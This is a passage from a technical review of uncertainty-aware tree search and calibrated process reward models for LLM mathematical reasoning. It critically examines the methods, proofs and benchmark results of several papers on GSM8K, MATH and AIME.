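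Training uses every random direction once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If μ is the ordinary estimate, *u* the random part and *y* the label, the two squared errors are (μ + *u* − *y*)² and (μ − *u* − *y*)², and their average is (μ − *y*)² + *u*². Training therefore pushes *u* towards zero on every prefix in the data, whatever its label. The remaining spread reflects how much a prefix differs from the training data. It does not measure how much the outcome depends on chance, or whether μ is accurate.

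To choose which prefixes to keep, the search uses group Thompson sampling:

1. It draws one ζ and uses it to calculate a value for every candidate.
2. It keeps the candidate with the highest value.
3. It draws a new ζ and repeats until it has enough different candidates. If too many draws return prefixes it has already chosen, it fills the place at random.

Near-copies of a step have similar representations, so a shared ζ raises or lowers their values together. Fifteen copies of a common step therefore do not get 15 separate chances at a randomly high value. With the standard deviations in the table above, and treating the two steps as independent, the rare step would get a higher value than the common one in about 9% of draws.

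Yu, Li and Wang tested the search on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. The table gives coverage by the number of finished solutions.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with ordinary values | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With one solution, the random draws lower performance by 7.6 points. With 16, they recover nearly all the coverage that ordinary value-guided search loses, and with 32, the uncertainty-aware search is still 4.2 points ahead of the ordinary one. But repeated sampling matches the uncertainty-aware search at 16 solutions while generating far less text. Selection failures fell by 14% where viable candidates were scarcest and by 6% elsewhere.

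An optimistic rule that ranked candidates by average value plus one standard deviation did worse than the ordinary value model. Yu, Li and Wang attribute this to the rule favoring extremely uncertain candidates. They did not test softmax selection with ordinary values, even though it had also made their earlier search keep viable prefixes more often. Some of the gain may therefore come from randomness in general.

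### Adaptive uncertainty-aware tree search

The method that Song, Ma and colleagues propose spends extra computation on scoring doubtful steps again. Its basic version works as follows:

1. The PRM scores each candidate seven times with dropout, and the search records the average and the spread.
2. A candidate whose spread exceeds a threshold counts as unfamiliar. (The paper applies the threshold of 0.003 to the standard deviation, but it makes sense only for the variance, since even the "familiar" step in the table has a standard deviation of 0.03.)
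3. The search adds a bonus to each unfamiliar candidate's average. If the result is no more than 0.04 below the best familiar candidate's average, the PRM scores the unfamiliar one more times.
4. The search divides the next continuations among all candidates by their average scores, using the REBASE formula.

Uncertainty thus counts in a step's favor when the method chooses which steps to re-examine, but neither for nor against it when the method chooses which to extend. An adaptive version adds a small network, trained by reinforcement learning on MATH problems, that adjusts the thresholds, temperatures and budgets at each step.

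The bonus is 0.3 × √(2 ln *t* / *K*), where *t* is the step number and *K* is the number of scorings. It does not depend on the spread, so every candidate gets the same bonus after the same number of scorings at a given step. The bonus is zero at the first step and 0.20 at the fifth step after seven scorings. In the question about 0.8 + 3.1, the rare first step averages 0.4 and would need 0.76 to qualify, so the search would not rescore it. Rescoring would hardly help anyway, because it brings the average closer to the PRM's mean score over all dropout patterns, which may be far from the true value.

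The same problem limits the theorem. Song, Ma and colleagues had shown that errors on unfamiliar steps can reduce expected accuracy in proportion to the number of steps, *T*. They now prove that the loss grows only as fast as ε√(*T* ln *T*), where ε is the chance that a step includes an unfamiliar candidate. The proof has three parts:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of *K* independent scores misses the true value by more than *U* = √(2 ln *t* / *K*) with probability at most 2/*t*⁴.
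2. If no average misses by more than *U*, the candidate with the highest total is at most 2*U* worse than the best one.
3. If *K* grows in proportion to *t*, the sum of these losses over all steps grows as √(*T* ln *T*).

The first part assumes that the PRM's scores are correct on average, even for unfamiliar steps. This rules out any consistent preference for common routes and leaves only noise, which repeated scoring can average out. The optimism also does not contribute to the proof, because every candidate at a given step receives the same bonus *U* and the ranking is the same without it. The bound is loose too. With ε = 0.1, ten steps and *K* = *t*, it allows a loss of 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

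The measured gains are more persuasive. The table shows accuracy averaged over 15 generator-PRM pairs and over budgets from 4 to 256 solutions.

| Method | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, the best earlier method | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Basic version | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Adaptive version | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.73% for the adaptive version on MATH, but its results for the 15 pairs average 72.4%. On MATH, the basic version beat DORA by an average of 3.2 points with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and about one point with each of the two better PRMs. With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, the basic version also beat best-of-N for all five generators, while ordinary beam search did so for only one.

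One PRM scoring takes 32 milliseconds and generating a step takes 571, so seven scorings take about 39% as long as generating a step. To account for this, the other methods in the comparison get the same amount of time to use on more candidates.

When Song, Ma and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates from the basic version, accuracy on MATH fell by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three pairings. However, the change also replaced the average of several scores with a single score. Averaging may improve the ranking by itself, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the benefit of finding unfamiliar steps.

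### Calibrated scores and adaptive budgets

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match the generator's actual success rate. For example, about 70% of attempts to continue from prefixes scored at 0.7 should succeed. Park and colleagues found that PRMs generally overestimate success, most of all with weak generators and hard problems. This is partly because their main PRM scores whether the steps so far are correct, rather than how likely the generator is to reach a correct answer from there. They fine-tuned the PRM on prefixes from 500 MATH training problems, labelling each prefix with the generator's own success rate.

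They then used the calibrated scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a chance *C* of at least one success is log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up. For *C* = 99%, that is seven attempts at *p* = 0.5 and 44 at *p* = 0.1. The system uses the 10% quantile for *p*. This cautious estimate increases exploration, since a wide range leads to more attempts.

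The table shows results on 500 MATH problems, with a limit of 64 solutions. The percentages in brackets are the share of the 64 that the adaptive system used.

| Generator | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (2%) | 46.2% (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (2%) | 83.7% (23%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2%) | 85.7% (31%) |

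The original scores were so high that the system usually stopped after one solution. Calibrating them fixed this and still saved between a third and three-quarters of the samples. On AIME problems, the calibrated system used at least 91% of the budget, so it saved little.

In beam search, the same formula can reduce the number of prefixes the search keeps, but ranking them cautiously puts unusual paths at a disadvantage. The search ranks prefixes by their 10% quantiles, so those with wide ranges end up near the bottom. If the best prefix has a quantile of 0.6, the formula gives six attempts. With eight continuations per prefix, one prefix is enough, and the search drops all the others. The search could therefore keep only a prefix that contains a common wrong step, if the reward model scores it high with a narrow range.

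Park and colleagues prove that, with unlimited sampling and perfect selection, the chance of success is at least *C* times the probability that the true success rate is above the quantile. This guarantee holds only if the test problems resemble the calibration problems, so it does not cover a shift from MATH to AIME.

### Disagreement among sibling steps

Huang and colleagues, who found that most continuations of a prefix are near-copies, also call their budget method "uncertainty-aware". It measures how much the candidate next steps differ by the average distance between their embeddings. If the distance is small, the search keeps only the two highest-scoring candidates and gives each two continuations instead of four. Otherwise, it uses the full budget.

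The largest reduction in generated tokens was with Qwen3-32B and MCTS on MATH, using the generator's own confidence as the scorer. Tokens per problem fell from about 134,000 to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. With a PRM as the scorer, tokens per problem fell from about 28,000 to 18,000, and accuracy stayed at 84%.

Variety among candidates doesn't measure the PRM's epistemic uncertainty, which can be high when all four candidates are the same step and low when they all differ. Huang and colleagues also tried the variance of the PRM's scores across the candidates, but this compares scores for different steps instead of repeated estimates for one step. Their supporting theorem concerns how many samples are needed to estimate the generator's uncertainty about its final answer, which can be low even when the answer is wrong. In the question about 0.8 + 3.1, all four samples are the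 common step 81% of the time. The method would then cut the budget on the problem where the search most needs another sample.

### Uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data

Uncertainty estimates are most useful on unfamiliar data, but the models that produce them have also had little training on such data. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, calibrating the PRM on MATH reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success on AIME from 0.35 to 0.10. However, most AIME prefixes have almost no chance of success, so lowering every score would achieve much of this reduction. When the prefixes were grouped by predicted success and every group was given equal weight, the gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.28. The calibrated PRM had evidently learned that the problems were hard, but had learned much less about which prefixes were promising.

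Modelling uncertainty does not always improve the scores. In the BayesianPRM experiments, BetaPRM, which predicts a distribution for each score, had a larger average calibration error than the standard PRM (0.29 against 0.26), though it was slightly better at choosing among 16 answers. Yu, Wu and Block found that the networks that reproduced the reward model's features most accurately were worse at selecting answers, apparently because they also reproduced the features of atypical answers. The dropout estimates also depend on the dropout rate, which worked best at about 0.10 for one PRM and 0.07 for another.

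An uncertainty estimate based on unfamiliarity also misses errors that the PRM learned from plentiful data. The common step in the running example scores 0.8 because it usually works, so the heads of an ensemble would agree on it and a pessimistic search would barely lower its score. If many rollout labels had marked the rare step as a failure, the heads would also agree on its low score, and an optimistic search would not raise it by much. Yu, Li and Wang acknowledge that a prediction with low uncertainty can still be wrong. Their method did not help on MATH, where the value model was poor, and they recommend improving that model before adding uncertainty estimates.
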